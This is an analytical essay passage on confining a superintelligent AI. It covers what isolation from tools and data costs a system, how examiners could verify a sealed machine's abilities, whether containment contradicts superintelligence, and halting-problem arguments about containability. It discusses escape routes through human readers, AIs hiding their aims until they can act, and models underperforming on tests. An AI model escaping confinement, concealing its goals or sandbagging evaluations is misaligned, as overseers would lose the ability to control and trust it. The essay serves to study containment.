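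A real AI trained on human writing would have read about Cavendish and Mercury before it was confined. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find out how much a system can discover from existing knowledge alone. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough and give the system everything known before it and nothing discovered later. If the system made the breakthrough, it would have done so without further contact with the world, at least in that case.

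Being cut off from the world would probably hinder some breakthroughs more than others. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, describe Max Planck's early formula for the radiation from hot bodies as an equation fitted to data, so someone had to take the measurements first. But they argue that the deepest changes in physics often begin where data are sparse or where people have misinterpreted them. A confined system with a good library would have a better chance of making changes of that kind.

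### Bodies, notebooks and search engines

General relativity is also the main example for people who think that a mind needs a body. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had little observational data and that data compression can't explain his discovery. According to a summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy credits the imagined bodily experience of an observer in a falling lift. Language models manipulate the words of physics without any such experience. The argument is a version of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body that moves and feels.

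Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, ask for even more. They say that a general intelligence must predict, remember, and choose and carry out its own interventions in the world, and that without the interventions it is "an inert oracle". They point out that people know where a dropped apple will go without solving equations, because they have lived among falling objects. They propose tests for such understanding but report no results from them.

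However, Einstein only imagined falling down a lift shaft, and he could have done that in a locked room. The embodied view is therefore more plausible as an account of how a mind comes to understand falling than of what it needs afterwards. A robot that had spent years dropping things would still understand falling after it was confined, whereas a language model with no such experience would still lack a body if it were given network access.

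Simulation might provide some of the missing experience, and Genewein and colleagues expect that an advanced AI could take on many different bodies in virtual worlds. A simulator can run in a sealed room, but it contains only the physics that its programmers knew or guessed, so practicing in it won't reveal a law they left out. Genewein and colleagues also report Neil Lawrence's argument that narrow communication has helped human intelligence, because people can convey so little of what they think that they have to build rich models of the world and of one another. If Lawrence is right, a system that developed behind a narrow channel might think better as a result, but narrowing the channel of a finished system would not improve its thinking.

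Another objection is that a mind can include things outside the head. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind, and taking it away would damage his mind. If an AI's stored notes and search engine are part of its mind in the same way, disconnecting them makes it less intelligent.

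Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person consults as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can use it easily and trusts it automatically. An AI's private file of notes might meet these conditions, but a search engine probably doesn't, because strangers write most of what it finds and a sensible user checks it. Cutting a machine off from its search engine would therefore probably deprive it of information without removing part of its mind. Some critics would also reject Otto's notebook, arguing that a thing can help somebody think without being part of the thinking.

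We can decide what confinement does without settling whether the notes are part of the system. If they are, wiping them changes the system itself, which makes the loss a built-in limit rather than confinement. A laboratory that wanted only to confine the system would have to lock the notes in with it. If the notes are not part of the system, losing them reduces its opportunities but not its intellect.

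Gwern draws the boundary more loosely, writing that there are only layers between an algorithm and the furthest part of its environment. Drivers who follow Google Maps become its appendages and change the traffic that it then has to predict. This is a good way to trace a system's influence, but if it also determined what belongs to a mind, everyone who consults an oracle would be part of it, and the laboratory could make its machine less intelligent by sending the reader home.

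### The same model with and without its tools

Evaluators can measure the immediate loss by testing a model with its tools and then without them. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) explains that if the model stays the same and only the software around it changes, any difference in scores comes from that software.

One common test is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took it once without tools and once with web search, access to web pages and the ability to run code. For the run with tools, the evaluators blocked known websites that discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site. Anthropic's *System Card* for the later Claude Mythos 5 also has scores with and without tools, as does LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, a collection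 of published results, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813.

Tools don't always help a model. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 on 656 unsolved research questions in biomedicine and graded its responses against a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The model did at least as well without tools on every type of checklist item, including items for citing real evidence, where looking things up ought to help most.

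| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% |
| OpenBioRQ, recalling facts | GLM-5.1 | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| OpenBioRQ, citing evidence | GLM-5.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 |

Without tools, the Claude models lost 7.9 and 5.5 points, while the DeepSeek model, which had less knowledge to begin with, lost 17.3. The source for the DeepSeek scores doesn't specify the tools, so it is safer to compare each model only with itself. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a quick internet search can't answer the exam's questions, so these drops probably understate what a sealed system would lose on ordinary factual questions. On another broad test, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), unlimited web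 search raised the scores of five leading models by 1.50 to 5.17 points.

How much tools help a model depends a good deal on the type of question. In *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, tools helped most clearly with questions about scientific papers, patents and clinical trials. Tasks involving specialised databases remained among the hardest, even for models that could search the web.

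*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested models with and without a program that simulates the chemistry of water. Every model answered some questions correctly only with the simulator and others only without it. Even when the simulator's output was short, GPT-5.2 got wrong half of the questions it had answered correctly without help, compared with about 9% for a Claude Sonnet model. Gwern's proof assumed that an agent can learn when not to act, which these models had not fully done.

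These comparisons test the same model with and without tools, so a lower score without tools reflects a loss of information and calculating power. They can't show what ten years of isolation would do, because each test is short and uses a model that had recently learned from a vast amount of human writing.

### Why mathematics suffers least

Genewein and colleagues include a table of limits that no superintelligence can escape, confined or not. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light, and others from logic and the theory of computation, such as problems that no program can solve. The table also lists limits that affect some fields much more than others. Experiments run in real time unless a computer can simulate them precisely enough, matter takes time and energy to rearrange, and observations are always incomplete and imprecise.

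Mathematics largely avoids these three limits. A mathematician doesn't need a sample or a telescope, and a program in the sealed room can check a proof line by line. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* describes deduction as the only kind of inference that guarantees truth, and a machine can deduce without contact with anyone. AI systems produced many of their celebrated proofs of 2026 in roughly this way, often in a form that a computer could check. A sealed system would still lack access to other mathematicians' new work, so it might spend a month proving a theorem that somebody outside had published the week before.

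Recent scores fit this picture, though they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 37.1% on a genetics benchmark and 49.3% on a medicinal chemistry benchmark. The gap may be due as much to the difficulty of the tests as to any need for experiments.

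Theoretical physics and engineering come next, since a sealed system can do a good deal wherever there are reliable equations or simulators. Confinement is a bigger handicap in experimental chemistry, biology and medicine, because nobody can yet simulate a living body accurately enough to replace a clinical trial. It is a bigger handicap still in economics and politics, because the people the system studies keep changing their behaviour.

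Confinement hurts a system most on subjects that depend on the news. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. If nothing available to a confined system correlates with last night's election result, the system can't work out that result, however intelligent it is.

Missing new knowledge could eventually affect whether a confined system counts as superintelligent, much as it would if people outside became cleverer. After thirty years without news, a system that was once better than doctors might not know of a treatment that every new doctor learns at medical school. It would probably overtake them again after a day with the journals, since it could still learn as fast as before. A laboratory could avoid most of this problem by sending in the journals every month, even if it let nothing out.

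## How could people outside tell that a confined system is superintelligent?

A laboratory may struggle to convince anybody that its sealed machine is superintelligent, even if it keeps the machine's knowledge up to date. Confinement that keeps the machine from exercising its abilities also hides most of the evidence for them. A machine could therefore be superintelligent without anyone outside having a good reason to believe it.

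Doctors have a similar problem with patients who can think but can't move.

### Patients who answer with their eyes

In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brain stem, usually from a stroke, takes away speech and movement in all four limbs but largely spares the rest of the brain. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* reports that 51 of Norway's 5.5 million people had the condition for more than six weeks in 2021.

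*Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (2009) describes three forms of the syndrome, which roughly match the three versions of the machine. Patients with the incomplete form keep some voluntary movement. Patients with the classical form can only blink or move their eyes up and down, so they communicate much as the lamp machine does. Patients with the total form are conscious but can't move even their eyes. Eye-tracking computers let classical patients use a word processor and go online. This is like replacing the machine's lamp with a screen, because the patient's brain stays the same.

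Ordinary tests of thinking require speech or hand movements. *Motor-Independent Cognitive Testing in Motor Degenerative Diseases* points out that when a paralysed patient scores badly on one, examiners can't separate the effects of the paralysis from those of any mental decline. The remedy is to design tests around the movements patients still have.

Neuropsychologists used eye-coded answers to test memory, attention, planning, language and verbal intelligence in ten people who had survived with locked-in syndrome for one to six years. Verbal intelligence was intact in every patient. Five patients did poorly on one or more of the other tests. In three of them the deficits could be due to further damage elsewhere in the brain, and the other two showed only weakness or tiredness on one or two tasks.

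Another team gave nine locked-in patients 19 short tests that needed only yes-or-no answers, and compared their results with those of 16 healthy people. The patients had trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic and problem solving, among other things, and four of them had deficits on at least three tests. The two teams disagree somewhat about how often locked-in patients have such problems, but answering one yes or no at a time was enough to show particular weaknesses as well as general competence.

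### Patients who give no sign

Some patients with brain injuries don't respond to anything a doctor asks at the bedside. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues looked for signs of thought in 353 adults at six centres in several countries. They gave instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" while recording brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, or EEG, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. A patient had to keep up the task for minutes, which takes memory and attention as well as understanding the words.

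Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of the brain tests, so a doctor relying on movement alone would have missed them.

Bodien and colleagues also gave the brain tests to 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, and only 43 of them (38%) responded. They had set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes misses more likely. The proportion of unresponsive patients who passed also varied from 2% to 45% between centres, partly because the centres used different tasks and recruited different patients. Passing is fairly good evidence that a patient is thinking, but failing is only weak evidence that they aren't.

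Doctors may also overestimate how conscious a silent patient is. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* describes two men with late-stage ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. They had lost their last means of communication 3 and 9 months earlier. Their doctors first supposed that they were fully conscious but completely locked in. The investigators later came to think that their consciousness was impaired.

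### Why a machine is harder to judge than a patient

These cases support the idea that a mind can be present without outward signs, and that a very narrow channel can reveal a good deal about it. Both points apply to machines, but the doctors' methods apply less well.

Doctors know what human brains can usually do. They may know that a patient taught French for thirty years, and they can compare the patient's scan with scans of healthy volunteers. A new kind of machine has no such comparison group. The patients also had to show only that they could do what most people can, not that they could outperform the best experts, so their examiners could have worked out the answers themselves.

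A brain scanner is also an output channel, since it sends information from inside the skull to people outside. The silent machine, by definition, has no such channel. An engineer might learn a lot by attaching a probe to its processors, but the machine would then no longer be silent.

A confined machine is easier to examine than a patient in one respect, because engineers can copy its program. They can connect the copy to a screen and test it for as long as they like. An exact copy has the same narrow abilities, so the results also apply to the sealed original. But the copy is unsealed, and a laboratory worried enough to seal the original may not want it to exist.

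### Twenty questions

Suppose that examiners ask the lamp machine twenty yes-or-no questions, and it gets them all right. If the questions are independent, the probability of doing this by guessing is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. The examiners can safely conclude that the machine wasn't guessing.

Examiners can't yet conclude from a perfect score on twenty questions that the machine is better than a human expert. An expert with a 95% chance of getting each question right has a 36% chance of getting all twenty (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To show that the machine is superhuman, the examiners need questions that experts often get wrong. If the best experts had only a 60% chance on each question, one of them would get a perfect score about once in 27,000 attempts.

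The questions must also be independent. Twenty questions that depend on the same fact are little better than one, and if the right answer is always yes, a lamp stuck on yes will answer them all correctly.

Even a perfect score on hard questions shows competence only in the fields the examiners asked about. A machine that knows everything about protein folding might be hopeless at contract law, and Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains. Even a narrow channel allows a broad test. Twenty questions in each of fifty fields make 1,000 questions, which the system could answer through the lamp in under 17 minutes at one a second. It is much harder to find 1,000 questions that experts get wrong but the examiners can mark.

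People who test unconfined models have the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A test can no longer rank models once several of them get nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used tests.

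The same paper describes a way to get more information from a test that has become too easy, by looking at how each model reached its right answers. A language model compared pairs of complete solutions, and the researchers used its judgments to predict how well the models would do on harder questions. The average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than with the scores alone, which could not separate the models at all. Hiding the models' reasoning roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science.

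Examiners who see only a lamp's verdicts don't get this information. They could ask the system to spell out its working one letter at a time, at about four hours a page, but they might misread it. In the same experiments, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and worked through problems at length before answering. People reading the working of a very unfamiliar machine could make the same mistake.

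A machine may do less than it can on a test, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. This is partly why evaluators sometimes test models with their safeguards off.

The silent machine can't take any of these tests. Results from before it was confined still count, but if nobody tested it then, people outside would have no evidence that it is superintelligent. They would have to rely on the builders' word, and the builders would be in little better position to know.

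### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

Examiners can check some answers even if they are much less clever than the machine. Suppose a host must choose a guest list from 1,000 people while satisfying thousands of rules. Each rule gives three options and requires at least one, such as "invite Anna, or leave out Ben, or invite Carl". There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, far too many to try one by one, and some sets of rules may be too hard for the best existing programs to solve. But anyone patient enough can check a proposed list against the rules.

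The lamp machine could send the list in 1,000 answers, one for each guest. If every earlier attempt to find one had failed, this would be impressive evidence, and examiners could check the list themselves without having to trust the machine. But if the machine only answered yes when asked whether a suitable list exists, it would have an even chance of being right by luck. Examiners with a narrow channel should therefore ask for something they can check, not only for a verdict. If no list works, the machine would have to prove that, and there may be no proof as short as a list.

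Computer scientists call the guest-list problem 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve its hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of guests. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

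OpenAI's refutation and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one, but that usually means reading only a few definitions. Such proofs suit the lamp well because a twenty-page proof would take about three and a half days to send at one answer a second, and Lean would reject a proof with a mistake in its reasoning.

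These results are strong evidence of superhuman ability in one field. Whatever settled the question of VP and VNP did something that able people had failed to do in more than four decades of work. This evidence doesn't depend on an examiner's opinion of style or on a comparison with an average student.

Results that outsiders can check leave open whether the same systems are superhuman at anything else. Laboratories publish the problems that their models solve, and outsiders seldom see a full list of the failures. Checkable fields may also be unusually favourable to AI. If a computer can mark an answer, engineers can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for every success, which they can't easily do for diplomacy or raising children. AI may therefore be furthest ahead in the fields that give the best evidence through a narrow channel, in which case generalising from them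 would overestimate its abilities elsewhere.

There is still a good case for using open problems, since their answers can't have leaked. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring AI systems on previously unsolved problems instead of tests with known solutions. But solving such a problem shows only that a system can do at least that much, and if the system fails, the problem may be too hard for anyone.

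### Perplexity, a test that needs no answers

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The examiners show it a document that it hasn't seen, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If p₁ to p_N are those probabilities, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Its log-perplexity is (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609)/3 ≈ 0.80. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as somebody choosing between 2.2 equally likely options.

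Perplexity is attractive for a confined system because the model can be tested without tools, accounts or a conversation partner. A program inside the lamp machine's room could calculate the average, and if it lay between 0 and 1, seven yes-or-no answers would be enough to report it to two decimal places. The examiners would have to trust that program. The silent machine couldn't report the average.

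In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to limit AI development. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, developers should agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

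Pachocki supports this with OpenAI's history. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely options instead of about 2.7. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

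That uncertainty makes perplexity a poor test of superintelligence by itself. Nobody could predict from the score which abilities would appear, and unlike an IQ score, it has no human average for comparison. The published figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, so they show how well the models predict one company's code. Some text is also unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, a difficulty Pachocki also acknowledges.

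Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

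Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a log-perplexity of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a scale that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

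Kaplan concludes that perplexity tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities, and the figures support this. If examiners knew only that a confined machine's perplexity was excellent, they would have some reason to expect a powerful intellect, but a mediocre perplexity wouldn't rule one out. Kaplan would also test trained models' abilities by having them answer questions or carry out tasks. To run such tests on a confined machine, a laboratory would have to give it a way to respond.

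### Right answers from a very long list

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection in 1981, which applies even to a machine that answers every question correctly. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would pass any conversation test of up to an hour, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

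A small version of this trick is easy with the lamp machine. If a company knows in advance which 1,000 yes-or-no questions the examiners will ask, it can store the answers in 125 bytes, less than a text message can hold. The machine would then get a perfect score without understanding any of the questions.

But the list would have to be far longer if the examiners chose new questions after the door had closed. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion were a sensible question, the list would be impossible to store.

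Block can accept all this, because the objection concerns what intelligence is, and a list that could exist only in principle is enough to make that point. The examiners, however, want to know what is probably in the room, and they can rule out a list that could not exist in practice. Whatever answers their new questions must therefore work out the answers from a much smaller store of knowledge, and doing that well across many fields is very close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

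Open problems help rule out a system that only looks up stored answers, since no programmer could have stored a proof of VP ≠ VNP before anyone had one. A hidden helper, such as a concealed cable to a stronger system, is a more likely trick. The answers alone would not reveal it, so the examiners would have to inspect the room.

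## Is "contained superintelligence" a contradiction?

Suppose the examiners search the room, find no hidden cable and announce that the machine inside is a superintelligence. A sceptic might reply that they have refuted themselves, because a real superintelligence would no longer be in the room. The argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence outperforms every human in every domain.
2. Getting out of confinement is a domain.
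3. So a superintelligence gets out of any confinement.
4. So whatever stays confined is not a superintelligence.

If the argument works, "contained superintelligence" is a contradiction, like "married bachelor", and the examiners had no need to test anything.

This version doesn't seem to have a well-known author. The reverse argument starts from the same third line and concludes that, by definition, nobody can contain a superintelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, comes close to this when he calls confining a superintelligence to a virtual world "almost certainly impossible: if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". But "almost certainly" makes this a prediction rather than a matter of definition. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, include action in their definition, since their superintelligent machine "is able to act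 on the external world". The silent machine doesn't meet that condition. However, defining a superintelligence as having an output doesn't show that nobody can take the output away.

The claims that a contained AI can't be superintelligent and that a superintelligent AI can't be contained are logically equivalent, but people could use them for opposite purposes. A campaigner might cite the second as a reason never to build a superintelligence. A company might cite the first to assure a regulator that its confined AI can't be superintelligent, since it hasn't escaped.

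### Better than anyone and still locked in

The third line doesn't follow from the first two, because a machine can be better than every human at a task and still fail at it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the best human experts would escape a certain room, and the machine has a one in 20 chance. The machine is fifty times as likely to escape as one of those experts, but it still fails 19 times out of 20.

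Some tasks are impossible for everybody. A chess player with only a king left loses to a king and queen within ten moves if the opponent plays correctly. A program that beats every grandmaster would lose that position to a schoolchild who had learned the technique, but it would still be a much better player than the schoolchild.

Arbital's definition allows for contained superintelligence, since it requires only the best possible performance on tasks that have a ceiling, such as noughts and crosses. Likewise, if a box has no way out, a machine that stays inside it has done as well as anything could.

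The first premise is also too strong. Bostrom's definition says "virtually all domains", so a machine that was very bad at escaping but excelled at everything else could still qualify. His definition also compares cognitive performance, and the cognitive part of an escape is working out where a box is weak. A machine could show that it is the best in the world at this by finding flaws in the blueprints of another box, without leaving its own.

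Even a system that escapes is confined at first. If confinement ruled out superintelligence, a machine that escaped on Thursday would not have been superintelligent on Wednesday, even though its program and hardware had not changed in between.

Finally, the argument leaves out motive. Chalmers's prediction has the condition "if it wants to escape", and an oracle whose only aim is to answer questions correctly may not want to. Its staying in the room would then be little evidence that it couldn't escape.

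### What the argument needs to assume about the box

To reach its conclusion, the argument has to say something about the box as well as the machine:

1. This box has a way out.
2. The machine is clever enough to find it and has the means to use it.
3. The machine wants to get out and has had enough time.
4. So the machine gets out.

This version is sound if its premises are true, but the first three lines are claims about a particular box and a particular machine. We would have to investigate whether they are true, whereas the meanings of the words are enough to show that there are no married bachelors.

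Arbital's account of superintelligence supports the second premise for many boxes. A superintelligence needn't know everything, but a person shouldn't be able to predict its mistakes. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody could justifiably say that it will guess 10% too low because it has forgotten how light hydrogen is. By the same reasoning, guards shouldn't expect the machine to overlook a flaw that they can see. If a human expert in the machine's position could find a way out, we should assume that the machine could too.

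That leaves boxes in which no human can find a flaw. Some may have flaws that only a superhuman intellect would notice, and others may have none. The builders can't tell which kind they have by looking harder, because they would find nothing either way. This is the best reason to take the contradiction argument seriously as a warning. The argument still isn't valid, because a box might have no flaws, or only flaws too obscure for even this machine to find.

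A superintelligence's limits are not much comfort. Arbital's example is a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot, but a flame-retardant jumpsuit would not protect anyone who walked into one. As the entry puts it, "bounded" does not imply "small". This corrects people who think that any limit makes a machine manageable, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could escape a particular box, let alone every box.

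A box that holds does provide some evidence about what is inside. Suppose that the examiners think it equally likely that a machine is a superintelligence or something much weaker, and that the box is a poor one, which a superintelligence would leave within a year with probability 90% and a weaker machine with probability 10%. If the machine is still there after a year, the probability that it is a superintelligence falls to

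(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

Now suppose the box is excellent, and the two probabilities are 5% and 1%. After a year, the probability that the machine is a superintelligence is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

When a machine fails to escape a well-sealed room, examiners learn almost nothing about it. The better the seal, the less they learn, so the company with the best-sealed room has the weakest case for saying that its machine can't be superintelligent because it hasn't escaped.

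Even the 10% figure holds only if the AI escapes as soon as it can. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI that had its own aims but was weaker than the people around it would have reason to hide those aims until it could achieve them. An AI that waits like this might stay in an insecure box for a long time.

### The person who reads the screen

Chalmers argues that an AI cannot be both perfectly confined and useful to us. He considers a "leakproof singularity", in which people develop ever more intelligent AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out, watch the systems there, and release them only if they turn out to be benign. He concludes that a truly leakproof version is "impossible, or at least pointless". A system must have some effect on us to be of any use or interest. At a minimum we have to observe it, and doing so lets information out of the simulated world to affect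 ours.

The silent machine meets Chalmers's standard of leakproofness, but nobody gets anything from it. The useful versions all leak, so the owner has to choose between containment and usefulness. Contained superintelligence still isn't a contradiction, because a machine can be superintelligent even if nobody benefits from it.

Chalmers adds that a leakproof world must also keep information about people from getting in, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could model human psychology. This requirement brings "contained superintelligence" closer to a contradiction. A system that had developed in complete ignorance of human beings would know nothing of their laws, languages or manners, so people could outperform it in those areas until someone let it study them. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" surely includes some of those areas.

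He expects confinement to fail against a superintelligence, which he places far above the best human minds, but thinks it has better prospects with earlier systems, including those only somewhat more intelligent than people. He also thinks building such systems in virtual worlds is almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

Chalmers is confident that a superintelligence would get out, mostly because people would be watching it and it could act through them. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the human reader is one of the machine's affordances. Similarly, a general under house arrest who may dictate letters can't leave the house, but he can still get his correspondents to do whatever they are willing to do for him.

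What a boxed system can affect depends partly on who reads its output. If it prints the design of a new drug, a chemist with a laboratory can make the drug and a health minister can order a trial, but a night watchman can do little with the same page. An AI laboratory that wants to know what its system can affect therefore has to look at who reads the output, what authority they have and how much they check before acting.

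It can also decide in advance what the reader may do. Suppose doctors consider two drugs acceptable for a patient and ask the lamp machine which to use. Whatever it answers, the patient gets a drug the doctors had already accepted. Ten such questions about ten patients have 1,024 possible sets of answers, all acceptable, and the worst the machine can do is choose the inferior drug every time. But it can't propose a third drug they hadn't thought of, which may be what the doctors most wanted from a superintelligence. Chalmers's dilemma applies here by degrees, because each additional thing the reader is willing to do on the machine's advice makes the machine both more useful and more able to affect the world.

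A superhuman understanding of people may not always be enough to persuade them. A perfect psychologist might study a guard and correctly conclude that no message would make that guard open the door, just as a perfect chess player can see that a position is lost. Chalmers says in a footnote that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. Facing a stubborn guard who doesn't have the key is an unfavourable circumstance. So by Chalmers's standard, a superintelligence could have a superhuman capacity to persuade and still remain confined.

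### What the halting problem shows

Alfonseca and colleagues seem to offer something stronger than a prediction, because they prove mathematically that the "containment problem" is incomputable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case. The proof depends on a 1930s result about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on any given input.

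Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If a perfect checker existed, somebody could write a program that ran the checker on itself, then stopped if the checker predicted it would run forever and ran forever if the checker predicted it would stop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

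Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any calculation T with any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I and then does something harmful.
3. The calculation harms nobody by itself, so the new program does harm if and only if T stops.
4. Harm's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
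5. T could be any calculation, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, let T search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. In 1742, Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists. The new program is harmful if and only if the conjecture is false, so a perfect judge of harm would also have to judge conjectures like this one perfectly.

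Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine's program can simulate any other program. Judging whether the machine is safe would then require judging the safety of every possible program, which no program can do.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't rule out confining a machine to a room with no output, because the paper uses "containable" in an unusual sense. A machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A room with no output fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions, and it doesn't need the Harm program because it never has to decide which actions to block.

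The assumption about simulation is also too broad. An ordinary laptop can run any program, within the limits of its memory, so the same reasoning would make the laptop's safety undecidable too. Few people would conclude from this that a laptop can't be confined.

CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity, makes the main objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers want to know about one program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable system would have little reason to run them.

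Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that some programs are predictable, but they doubt that this helps. Methods for proving programs correct work only on restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. This is a reasonable worry about how hard verification would be, but the theorem doesn't establish it. CSER's researchers accept that a system can be decidable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

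One of the paper's examples now favours the critics. A busy beaver is a program that does as much as possible before stopping, compared with other programs of the same size. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and there were about 40 other programs that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled those cases with a computer-checked proof that no five-state program that stops runs longer than the record holder. People solved the five-state problem even though the general problem is undecidable.

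A gatekeeper can also decline to answer. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that the halting result allows an algorithm that answers correctly for some inputs, and that such an algorithm can fail on the others by giving no definite answer. A cautious gatekeeper could release only what it had shown to be harmless, which would mean holding back some harmless things too, perhaps most of them. Alfonseca and colleagues say that in practice we must accept some error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but this gatekeeper could err only by refusing too much. Someone would still have to define harm precisely enough for a program to use. The proof assumes such a definition, and producing one may be the harder task.

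Alfonseca and colleagues also suggest that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because a related theorem of Henry Gordon Rice implies that no program can tell in general whether a machine displays superintelligence. The same reply applies, since the examiners have only one machine to assess and don't need a test that works on every possible machine.

### If intelligence were power

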